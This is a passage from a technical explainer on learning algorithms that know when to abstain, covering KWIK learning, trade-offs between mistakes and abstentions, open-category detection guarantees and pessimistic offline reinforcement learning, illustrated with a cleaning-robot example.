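The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must not exceed a bound B(ε, δ). Without this bound, a learner could meet the accuracy requirement by always answering "I don't know". Li and colleagues ideally want the bound to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

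Suppose the robot predicts its stopping distance, with ε at 10 centimetres and δ at 0.05. In at least 95% of runs, every prediction must be within 10 centimetres of the true distance. This is much stronger than requiring 95% of its predictions to be that accurate.

Two older models of learning make different demands. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

| Model | Source of the inputs | When the learner sees true outputs | What the guarantee limits |
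|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | a fixed distribution | during an initial training period | errors on later inputs |
| Mistake-bound | anything, even an adversary | after each mistake | the total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | anything, even an adversary | after each "I don't know" | the total number of abstentions |

A mistake-bound learner must always predict, and its last mistake could come after a million correct answers. Any KWIK learner can be turned into a mistake-bound learner with the same bound by having it guess whenever it would have abstained. Turning a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can make the bound exponentially larger.

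### How a learner can be certain

The simplest KWIK algorithm memorises answers. It abstains the first time it sees each input, stores the answer it is then given, and repeats that answer whenever the same input returns. This is the strictest definition of familiarity, since only exact repeats count. A robot that acted only on familiar camera images would never move under this definition, because its images would never repeat exactly.

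The enumeration algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, it predicts that output. Otherwise it abstains, observes the true output and discards every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis but never the true one, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

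Li and colleagues give the example of a learner that has to predict whether a group of bar patrons will fight. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner doesn't know who these two are. If the only patrons are Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses about who has which role. On the first night, Ann and Bob come. The two hypotheses with Cal as the peacemaker predict a fight and the other four don't, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which leaves only those two. If Ann and Cal come the next night, both remaining hypotheses predict peace, so the learner can too, even though it still doesn't know whether Ann or Bob is the instigator.

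With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times. Memorisation might need to abstain on more than a million different groups.

Enumeration checks every rule in the class, so if the class contains the true rule and all the rules that fit the data agree on a prediction, that prediction must be right. An ensemble of networks can't guarantee this because it samples only a few of the rules that fit the data. However, checking every rule is impractical for very large classes.

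Some infinite classes need very few abstentions. Suppose the robot has to predict its distance from a charging beacon at an unknown point on a flat floor. After one abstention, the measured distance places the beacon on a circle around the robot. A second measurement from another spot leaves at most two possible points, where the two circles meet. A third measurement from any spot off the line through the first two identifies the beacon's location. After two measurements, the robot can already predict its distance from anywhere on that line, because both possible points are equally far from each spot on it.

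When observations are noisy, the learner has to average them. To predict the probability that a coin lands heads, it abstains on the first T tosses and then reports the share of heads, where

T = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, T is 185. Halving ε raises T to 738, while reducing δ to 0.001 instead raises it only to 381.

A learner can meet this accuracy requirement and still miss a rare hazard. If a fire breaks out on one night in 10,000, a learner that observes 185 nights without a fire will report a probability of 0, which is within the required 0.1 of the truth. With ε at 0.0001, the formula gives 184 million nights, although it overestimates the number needed for rare events.

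### Working out which costs are unknown

Li and colleagues use a route-finding problem to show how a learner can identify gaps in its knowledge of a linear function. Each road has three features, which are 0 or 1, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know them. The top, middle and bottom routes cost 12, 13 and 14. (The paper first gives 15 for the bottom route, but its later calculation gives 14.)

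An ordinary learner might begin with the middle route because it is the shortest. It finds four roads with features (1, 1, 1) that cost 3 each and one road with features (1, 0, 0) that costs 1. The weights 1, 1 and 1 fit these costs exactly and give predicted route costs of 14, 13 and 14, so the learner keeps taking the middle route and never discovers that the top one is cheaper.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs are the same under all weights that fit the data. The bottom route has a road with features (0, 1, 1), which equals (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, 0), so this road must cost 3 − 1 = 2. The learner is therefore certain that the bottom route costs 14. The top route has roads with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed roads produces, so their cost is unknown. If the agent tries the top route, it finds that these roads cost nothing, and it can then calculate the cost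 of any road.

With d features and no noise, this method needs at most d abstentions. With noise, an early algorithm's bound on abstentions grew roughly as d³/ε⁴. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) presents an algorithm that needs less data and less computation.

A learner that does not know which kind of rule applies can run one KWIK learner for each kind and abstain whenever any of them abstains or two of them disagree. In Li and colleagues' example, the output is either the input's distance from an unknown point on a line or a straight-line function of the input. Both kinds of rule fit the two observations, an output of 2 for the input 2 and an output of 4 for the input 8. For the input 1, the first kind gives 3 and the second gives 5/3, so the combined learner abstains.

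### The price of certainty

Suppose ten yes-or-no sensor readings describe each floor panel, and exactly one of the 1,024 possible combinations marks a panel that will collapse. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict "safe" until it is wrong once, but a KWIK learner must abstain on every new combination until it finds the dangerous one. In the worst case it abstains on 1,023 combinations, which leaves only the dangerous one. With n readings, the worst case is 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions.

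*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" because of problems like this. Whether it is excessive depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the first learner's only mistake here is to call the collapsing panel safe.

One compromise is to let the learner make a few mistakes. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed how much this reduces abstentions on yes-or-no questions. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each answer. If the minority has fewer than 32 hypotheses, it predicts the majority's answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

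Each abstention removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the learner can abstain at most 32 times before its first mistake. After a mistake, only the minority hypotheses remain. There are fewer than 32 of them, so enumeration needs fewer than 32 more abstentions. The learner therefore abstains fewer than 64 times in total, and a refined version of the rule reduces this bound to about 45.

In general, a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. The table applies this bound to 1,024 hypotheses, using the simple rule. The first row comes from enumeration, and the last comes from always predicting the majority's answer.

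| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to test every floor from the bottom up. With two eggs and 100 floors, you can drop the first from floor 14, then 27, then 39 and so on. When it breaks, you use the second egg to test the floors above the last safe one, one at a time. This takes at most 14 drops, close to √(2 × 100). The learning problem corresponds to a building with |H| floors and k + 1 eggs, with one extra egg for each permitted mistake.

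The bound holds for any finite class, but some classes are easier. With the floor panels, for example, a learner that is allowed one mistake never has to abstain.

In some problems, the learner can also limit its mistakes to the less dangerous kind, such as calling a safe floor slippery. Suppose there are 20 cleaning products, some of them slippery, and a floor is slippery if it has at least one slippery product on it. One of Sayedi and colleagues' algorithms sorts the products into slippery, harmless and undecided. It predicts "slippery" if the floor has a known slippery product and "safe" if every product on it is known to be harmless. Otherwise, it predicts "slippery" if two or more products on the floor are undecided and abstains if only one is.

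Each mistake shows that at least two undecided products are harmless, and each abstention settles whether one product is harmless. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most 20 − 2M times. It never calls a slippery floor safe, so its only mistakes are safe floors that it calls slippery. The limit on mistakes holds only if the learner finds out after every prediction whether the floor was slippery, and it won't find out if the robot avoids floors predicted to be slippery. The robot might then avoid some safe floors forever, but the learner would still never call a slippery floor safe.

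### Counting only needless abstentions

KWIK counts every abstention, but a robot that stops in a strange place may be doing exactly what its designers want. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) discusses a model, introduced by Goel and colleagues, that counts mistakes on all inputs but abstentions only on familiar ones. Of the T inputs the learner receives, the familiar ones come independently from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the rest. The learner never finds out which are which.

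This makes some problems learnable that KWIK can't handle. Suppose the robot has to predict whether it can climb a slope, and it can climb anything up to some unknown angle. The environment can always choose an angle between the steepest slope the robot knows it can climb and the shallowest one it knows it can't, so no finite number of KWIK abstentions is enough.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner that solves this problem if it knows the distribution of familiar inputs. It makes at most

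d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

mistakes, and its expected number of needless abstentions is at most 2T/β. Engineers choose β. The number d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For slopes, d is 1, because no rule in the class can call a steep slope climbable and a shallow one not. With 10,000 inputs and β = 10,000, the learner makes at most 32 mistakes and needlessly abstains at most twice on average.

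Roughly, the learner predicts on slopes in the undecided range while familiar slopes fall there often enough, and each mistake shrinks the range. Once fewer than about one in β familiar slopes would fall there, the learner can abstain on slopes in that range, because this will rarely affect a familiar input.

The trade-off is much worse if the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves that for some class with a VC dimension of 1, and for any α from 0 to 1, every learner will, on some stream of T inputs, average at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions. The case closest to KWIK is α = 0, where a learner that keeps its expected number of mistakes below 1/32 on every stream will, on some stream, needlessly abstain on at least half of the inputs on average.

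If the learner instead balances the two kinds of error, Yu and Blanchard's algorithm limits both to about T^(3/4) over T inputs. Blanchard and colleagues reduce this limit to about √(dT), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For a million inputs and d = 1, the limit falls from roughly 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These results for unknown distributions assume that the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. An acting agent breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it encounters next. Blanchard and colleagues also prove bounds for adversaries that react to the learner, but only for classes with additional structure. For linear classifiers with p features, the bound on needless abstentions includes a factor of p⁵, which is 100,000 for ten features.

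### Using "I don't know" to explore

KWIK allows any sequence of inputs, so it still applies when the inputs depend on the agent's actions. Li and colleagues designed it for this setting, and in particular to generalise R-max, the exploration algorithm mentioned earlier. R-max counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. It treats a state and action as unknown, and assigns them the highest possible reward, until it has enough data to estimate their transition probabilities accurately.

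The agent then plans with this optimistic model. If the plan stays among known states and actions, the model is accurate and the plan is close to the best one. If the plan leads somewhere unknown, the agent collects data there. Each unknown state-action pair needs only a limited amount of data, so the agent can take only a limited number of poor steps. The same argument works if another KWIK learner replaces the counting. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017), for example, uses a KWIK version of linear regression and assigns the maximum reward wherever the learner outputs "I don't know".

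The agent may need to explore a lot. With 100 states and four actions, the learner has 40,000 probabilities to estimate. If ε is 0.1 and the learner divides a δ of 0.05 equally among them, the coin formula gives 715 observations for each. One attempt at an action provides an observation for all 100 possible next states, so the agent needs 715 attempts at each of the 400 combinations of state and action, or 286,000 in total.

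A learner has fewer probabilities to estimate if it knows the structure of its environment. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe the state and the learner can take four actions. There are then 1,024 states and about 4.2 million transition probabilities. If each feature's next value depends only on the action and three known features, the learner needs 10 × 8 × 4 = 320 probabilities.

R-max's optimism is dangerous if mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the robot has 20 steps left and can earn half a point per step in a room it knows, for a total of 10 points. If the maximum reward is one point per step, R-max values an unexplored corridor at up to 20 points, so the robot goes there. If the corridor ends at a staircase, the robot falls. With the settings above, the algorithm would require another 714 attempts. The guarantee limits how many poor steps the agent takes but not how bad each one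 is. A pessimistic agent can respond to the same "I don't know" by assigning the corridor a low value and staying away.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

These guarantees all assume that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Suppose the class contains only rules in which the robot's stopping distance is proportional to its speed. As in the earlier example, the true distance grows with the square of speed, from 0.2 metres at 1 metre per second to 1.8 metres at 3 metres per second. The learner abstains at 1 metre per second and observes a distance of 0.2 metres. Only one rule in the class fits, so the learner predicts 0.6 metres at 3 metres per second without abstaining, and the robot brakes too late and hits a wall.

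The learner has followed the algorithm correctly. It abstains when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and here only one remains. The speed of 3 metres per second is new, but the algorithm doesn't measure novelty.

The KWIK protocol gives a learner no way to recover if the true rule is outside its hypothesis class. Li and colleagues require the bound on abstentions to hold even then, so the learner can't abstain forever. When it predicts wrongly, it doesn't find out, because it observes true outputs only after abstaining. After a wrong prediction caused a crash, a real robot could detect the crash, and enumeration would then show that no hypothesis fits, which proves that the class is wrong.

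A larger class would prevent this crash. If the distance can depend on both speed and its square, the features are (1, 1) at 1 metre per second and (3, 9) at 3 metres per second. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the learner abstains at both speeds and then predicts correctly at every speed. It will still be wrong on a wet floor if no rule in the class accounts for wetness. If engineers enlarged the class until it contained every possible function, the learner would have to abstain on every new input, as memorisation does.

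Li and colleagues left learning without realizability as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relax the assumption by letting the hypothesis class represent the environment with some error. They show that an efficient learner of this kind can still be used to build an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard model, even for simple problems.

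Tolerating approximation error helps only if the error is small enough for the task. For speeds up to 3 metres per second, even the best rule that makes stopping distance proportional to speed is wrong by about 31 centimetres at some speeds. That may be acceptable if the robot always leaves half a metre of clearance. On ice, the same rule could be wrong by several metres.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops realizability in a different way. It assigns a penalty to each mistake and each abstention, and KWIK is roughly the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite. Its guarantees concern regret, which is how much the learner's total penalty exceeds that of the best rule in some comparison class. So if the best rule makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 inputs, a learner can have low regret and still make about 100 mistakes.

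The 2026 results on injected inputs still require realizability. The adversary can choose any slope, but the true answer must follow a rule in the class, even for injected inputs. If ice makes a shallow slope impossible to climb and the rules in the class depend only on the angle, the bounds no longer apply.

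## Can a system be guaranteed to notice a category it was never taught?

No method can guarantee, from familiar data alone, that a system will notice every kind of new category. Researchers have proved guarantees for cases where new inputs are a known distance from familiar ones, or where engineers have unlabelled data that contain some of the new inputs.

Researchers call the task of detecting untaught categories open-set recognition or open-category detection. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can track environmental change. (A different team developed the energy score.) Suppose the classifier knows 20 species, and 50 of 1,000 specimens belong to other species. It can only answer with one of its 20 labels, so it gets all 50 wrong. Even if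 it never confuses the species it knows, its error rate is 5%. More training on the same 20 species wouldn't help, because none of its labels would be correct for those 50 specimens.

In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues formalised the problem in terms of open space, the region of feature space outside the training data. An ordinary classifier divides all of feature space among its labels, so it also assigns labels in open space, where it has no data to support them.

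### What familiar data cannot reveal

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect new ones. They call detection learnable if, with enough data, a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest error its class of rules allows. One rate of improvement must hold for every combination of familiar and new distributions under consideration.

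A system can't be guaranteed to notice a new category if its distribution overlaps with that of the familiar ones. Suppose a robot recognises new objects by their length. Familiar objects are spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimetres, and new ones between 8 and 18, so a fifth of each group lies in the overlap between 8 and 10. If 10% of all objects are new, classing everything in the overlap as familiar gives an error rate of 2%, and classing it all as new gives 18%. If 90% are new, the two error rates swap. The training data contain only familiar objects, so they are the same in both cases and can't be used to tell which rule is better. Tossing a coin for each object in the overlap would give an error rate of 10% in both cases, 8 percentage points above the best.

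Fang and colleagues derive a condition that every learnable problem must meet. If α is the share of new inputs, then for every α

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on new inputs.

The right side is 0 in the example because a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and a rule that rejects everything makes none on new ones. The left side is 2% when α is 10%, so the condition fails. If the distributions are unrestricted, some will overlap, and detection is not learnable with any class of rules that offers more than one way to separate familiar from new. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so evaluating the ranking instead of a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

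Ruling out overlap between familiar and novel data doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable either. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that it would be learnable if the class of candidate rules contained a perfect one and was simple enough for ordinary learning. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), using a very simple class in which each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one.

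Suppose every object has a number, which is 0.37 for all new objects and never 0.37 for familiar ones. The rule "accept everything except 0.37" would be perfect, but seeing a thousand familiar numbers rules out only a thousand of the infinitely many numbers that could be the forbidden one. If the learner accepts numbers it hasn't seen before, it will miss every new object, and if it rejects them, it may reject almost every familiar object too.

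Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning rule can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. If 10% of objects are new (α = 0.1), this limit is 9%, while accepting everything gives an error rate of 10%. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a detector will fail on any particular problem. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because their data have helpful properties.

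### Assumptions that make detection learnable

The most direct such property is distance. If engineers know that every new input lies more than some distance τ from every possible familiar input, the learner can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept a new input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as its training data grow. This method resembles a nearest-neighbour detector, except that the engineers know the right threshold in advance.

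The amount of data needed can still be enormous. Suppose distance means the largest difference in any one feature, and familiar objects span a range of 10τ in each feature. Engineers can divide this region into cells of width τ. One training example in a cell is enough for the learner to accept the whole cell. With k cells and n examples, the expected share of familiar objects in cells without an example is at most k/(2.718n). To guarantee that this share is below 1%, the learner needs about 370 examples for one feature, 37,000 for three features and 370 billion for ten. It needs fewer if familiar objects occupy only some of the cells.

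If engineers can't limit how widely familiar inputs spread, the learner will still succeed eventually, but no one can calculate in advance an amount of data that is enough for every case. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability, and it accounts for several of their positive results.

They also show that smoothness can replace a minimum distance between familiar and new inputs. If the two groups don't overlap and the density of new inputs can't change abruptly, that density must be low near any familiar input, so a small enough region around each training example will contain few new inputs. A similar argument works if the density of familiar inputs is smooth.

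We could also assume that anything between two familiar inputs is familiar. With one feature, the learner can then accept everything between the smallest and largest values it has seen. With two features, it can accept the smallest polygon that contains its examples, but this fails if almost all familiar inputs lie on a circle. A polygon with its corners on the circle touches it only at those corners, so the learner will reject almost every new familiar input. Requiring the familiar data to have a density, which prevents the data from concentrating on a curve, makes detection learnable again, though only in the non-uniform sense.

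For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that when known and novel data don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but that doesn't help much in practice because there are so many possible images. For images with 3,072 colour values, each with 256 levels, the number of possibilities has about 7,400 digits.

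The familiar data can't confirm any of these assumptions about new inputs. For example, the assumption that new objects lie at least τ away from familiar ones in feature space fails if a sleeping grey cat has the features of a rag.

### Setting a threshold with contaminated data

Liu and colleagues avoid assumptions about distance by using a second dataset. The first contains only familiar categories. The second is an unlabelled mixture, such as a new batch of insects, in which a known share α belongs to new categories. Any detector can supply the scores.

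Let F₀(u), F_a(u) and F_m(u) be the shares of familiar inputs, new inputs and the mixture that score at or below u. The mixture combines the other two, so

F_m(u) = (1 − α)F₀(u) + αF_a(u),

which gives

F_a(u) = [F_m(u) − (1 − α)F₀(u)] / α.

Engineers can measure F₀ and F_m directly and calculate F_a without knowing which objects are new. To miss at most 5% of new objects, they choose the highest threshold at which F_a is at most 5%. The table gives an example with α = 10%.

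| Threshold | Clean objects at or below it | Mixture at or below it | New objects missed (calculated) | Familiar objects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 63.2% | 2% | 30% |
| 4 | 85% | 77.0% | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 95% | 87.5% | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | 99% | 94.1% | 50% | 1% |

At a threshold of 4, the calculation is (0.770 − 0.9 × 0.85) / 0.1 = 0.05, so the engineers choose 4. Among another 10,000 objects from the same mixture, they can expect to catch 950 of the 1,000 new ones and flag 1,350 of the 9,000 familiar ones.

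Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. Suppose the engineers measure 86.0% instead of 87.5% in the third row. They will calculate that a threshold of 5 misses 5% of new objects, when it misses 20%. With only 500 objects in the mixture, chance would produce an underestimate at least this large about one time in six, even if the clean data were exact.

To rule out such errors with probability at least 1 − δ, Liu and colleagues require each dataset to have more than

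n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

objects, where ε is the extra share of new objects that the system may miss because of sampling error. If δ and ε are both 0.05 and α is 10%, n is about 315,000. With probability at least 95%, a threshold set to catch 95% of new objects will then catch at least 90%. If α is 1%, n rises to 35 million.

The bound is loose. In tests on artificial data with a target of 98%, the method caught an average of 97.5% of new items when each dataset had 10,000 items and α was 10%. It did much worse when new items were scarce. With 100 items per dataset and α = 1%, the mixture contained about one new item on average, and the method caught only 71% of new items in later tests.

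An upper limit on α is enough for the guarantee, provided that new items tend to score at least as high as familiar ones, but a limit even slightly above the true value can cause many more false alarms. If the engineers in the example use 11% instead of 10%, they will calculate that even a threshold of 3 misses 8% of new objects. They will have to set it below 3 and flag more than 30% of familiar objects instead of 15%. Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity on real data, where overstating α by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points.

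The method does not guarantee any limit on false alarms. If the detector assigned scores at random, the method would catch 95% of new objects by flagging 95% of all objects. False alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets and were higher on image collections.

The guarantee also assumes that future new objects come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share can change. If the mixture contained cats and toys, the guarantee doesn't cover an open floor panel. It is also an average over all new objects, so a system that catches 90% of them could still miss every member of a rare category. Liu and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee is unsuitable against an adversary, who can choose new inputs that the detector will miss.

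### Abstaining on suspicious test data

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds even if an adversary chooses the test inputs. The classifier receives labelled training data and a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, and it may abstain on some of them. It needs the batch because an adversary who finds one input that it gets wrong can submit that input thousands of times, and the repetition is suspicious even if each copy looks ordinary. Similarly, a thousand objects with the number 0.37 would stand out in a batch, even though a learner with only familiar data couldn't identify that number.

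Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then looks for another rule in the class that agrees with this classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

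Suppose the robot knows that it should wash objects lighter than some unknown weight. In training, it saw rags of up to 0.5 kilograms, which it should wash, and buckets of at least 2 kilograms, which it shouldn't. It learns to wash anything under 1.9 kilograms. The test batch contains 10,000 objects, including 2,000 kittens that weigh 1 kilogram each. A limit of 0.6 kilograms fits the training data equally well but would exclude the kittens. The kittens make up 20% of the batch, so the robot abstains on everything between 0.6 and 1.9 kilograms.

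With n training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron misclassifies at most a share

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

of the test inputs and would reject at most the same share of an ordinary batch. Here d is again the VC dimension, which is 1 for a single weight limit. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 5.4%. For some classes, no algorithm can do much better than √(d/n), so halving the combined rate of errors and rejections takes about four times as much data. Ordinary learning needs only about twice as much.

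An error limit of 5.4% can still allow serious harm. If the batch contained 100 kittens instead of 2,000, they would make up only 1% of it. No alternative rule would disagree on enough inputs to trigger an abstention, and the robot would wash all 100. The limit is also a share of the whole batch, so if the robot abstains on 90% of it, more than half of the remaining answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

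The number of abstentions depends on how much of the batch is new. If an adversary replaces 20% of an ordinary batch, Rejectron may abstain on up to 25.4% of the altered batch. If the adversary replaces the whole batch, there is no useful limit on abstentions. Goldwasser and colleagues argue this is unavoidable, because rejecting most of a batch is sometimes the right response.

The theorem also assumes that the correct answers follow a single rule in the class, in both training and testing. That assumption suits a question like "should I wash this?", which has an answer for cats too. For classifiers with many labels, Goldwasser and colleagues offer a version that ignores labels. It looks for two rules that agree on the familiar inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which they differ. It can work alongside any classifier, but it may reject more inputs than necessary.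 In an experiment with a network trained on lower-case letters and tested on a mix of lower-case and capital letters, the simplest version mostly rejected capitals.

### When inputs arrive one at a time

A robot can't wait for 10,000 objects before it decides what to do with the first. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies inputs that arrive one at a time, some familiar and some injected by an adversary. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was familiar. The learner sees the correct answer after each input, even if it abstained.

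The learner must decide when a guess is worth the risk. In the simplest case, it measures its uncertainty as the probability that the remaining rules disagree about a random familiar input. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether it can climb dry slopes between 10° and 20°, and 10% of familiar slopes are spread evenly over this range. It encounters a dry slope of 11°. If it can climb this slope, the uncertainty will fall to 9%, and if it can't, to 1%. The robot should predict that it can, because if it is wrong, the mistake will at least remove most of its uncertainty.

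Now suppose wet slopes have a separate limit and all familiar slopes are dry. If an adversary injects a wet slope, neither answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty about dry ones, so a mistake would teach it nothing useful and it abstains. Yu and Blanchard use a version of this test in their 2026 algorithm, which estimates the uncertainty from data. While that uncertainty remains substantial, the learner abstains if each answer would leave at least 90% of it.

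Goel and colleagues prove that a learner that knows the distribution of familiar inputs can keep its total mistakes and needless abstentions over T inputs to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension of the class. If the learner doesn't know the distribution, they prove a limit of order √(T log T) for classes with a VC dimension of 1. For a million inputs and d = 1, ignoring constants, these limits are about 14 and 3,700. Later work by Blanchard and colleagues covers more classes. None of these results limits abstentions on injected inputs, so if 90% of the robot's inputs are new, it may abstain 90% of the time and still satisfy the guarantee.

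### Certified low confidence

The guarantees so far limit error rates over many inputs. A certificate can instead cover every input in a region, without assuming how often those inputs occur. Meinke and Hein (2019) use this approach in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* to keep ReLU networks from becoming more confident far from their training data.

They combine an ordinary classifier with two density models, one for familiar inputs, a(x), and one for a broad collection of other images, b(x). With M labels and equal weight on the two models, the final probability of label y is

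p(y | x) = [p_net(y | x) × a(x) + (1/M) × b(x)] / [a(x) + b(x)],

where p_net is the network's own probability. Where a is much larger than b, the result is close to the network's answer. Where b is much larger, every label gets a probability close to 1/M.

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian in b is wider than every Gaussian in a, so a shrinks much faster than b far from the data. Suppose the input is a single sensor reading, there are three labels, and both densities are centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 for a and 3 for b. If the network is 100% confident everywhere, the combined confidence is 83% at a reading of 0, 37% at 3 and 33.3% at 5. Meinke and Hein give a formula for the distance beyond which no label's probability can exceed 1/M by more than a chosen margin.

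They also calculate an upper limit on confidence for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen point. In one test, they started with images of random noise and searched the region around each one for the image that made each detector most confident. With ten labels, their model's confidence was certified not to exceed 11% anywhere in these regions. Every other method they tested failed on at least one dataset, where it rated some altered noise image at least as familiar as a typical training image.

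The certificate doesn't guarantee that the model will notice a new category. If a photograph of a cat lies in a region where a is larger than b, the model may still label it a rag with high confidence. The distances come from pixel values, adjusted for how they vary in the training data, so they don't measure whether an image contains an animal. The model also keeps the network's ranking of the labels, so its top label is the same as the network's even where its confidence is certifiably low. A robot therefore benefits only if it checks the confidence before it acts.

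## How is an agent trained to assume the worst about states it has not seen?

Suppose an agent can choose between a known action with a reward of 0.5 and an untried action with a fixed but unknown reward between 0 and 1. An optimistic agent assumes the unknown reward is 1, so it tries the action. If the reward turns out to be 0.2, the agent loses 0.3 once and goes back to the known action. A pessimistic agent assumes the unknown reward is 0, so it never tries the action. It avoids that loss, but if the reward is actually 0.9, it misses out on 0.4 every time it acts, without ever finding out.

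Engineers make an agent pessimistic by lowering the values of poorly known states and actions during training, then having it maximize total reward as usual. Most methods for doing this come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions itself. A person or an earlier policy collects the data as a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Offline learning suits tasks like driving and medicine, where trial and error could injure people, but the agent can't correct an optimistic estimate by testing it.

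### Why maximizing selects overestimated actions

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an example with 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first gives 1 with probability 0.99, and the other 999 give 1 with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. About ten of the bad actions will have given 1 on their only try, so their average in the data is 1, while the good action's average is about 0.99. An agent that takes the action with the highest average will almost always take a bad one.

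Buckman and colleagues prove that the loss from choosing by estimates is at most

(true value of the best option − highest estimate) + largest overestimate of any option.

In the example this is (0.99 − 1) + 0.99 = 0.98, which is exactly what the agent loses. The first part is small if even one good option has a fair estimate. The second is small only if no option is greatly overestimated, which is much harder to ensure. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble the example, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data are too limited to evaluate most of them. Some bad policies will then look excellent by chance.

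When a task has many steps, an overestimate also spreads to earlier ones. Many agents learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. A common training method moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. The maximum includes actions that never occur in the data. Suppose a human operator always drove the cleaning robot slowly down a ramp or stopped at the top. The network learns values of 4 for driving slowly and 3 for stopping, and extrapolates a value of 9 for full speed. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for the step before the ramp becomes 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, when it should be 4.6 if driving slowly is best. An agent that could practise would try full speed, crash and lower its estimate, but an offline agent has nothing to correct the error.

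### Lower confidence bounds

One remedy is to subtract a margin of error from each estimate. If an action has n tries that pay between 0 and 1, a standard margin for 1,000 actions is

Γ = √(ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2n)).

All 1,000 estimates are then within their margins with probability at least 95%. In Buckman and colleagues' example, Γ is 0.023 for the good action and 2.3 for every other action. The good action scores about 0.97 and the others score below 0, so the agent takes the good one.

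Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step h, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a margin Γ_h(s, a), limits the result to the possible range of rewards and picks the action with the highest score. If the margins cover the estimation errors at every state, action and step, then

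loss ≤ 2 × Σ_h E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

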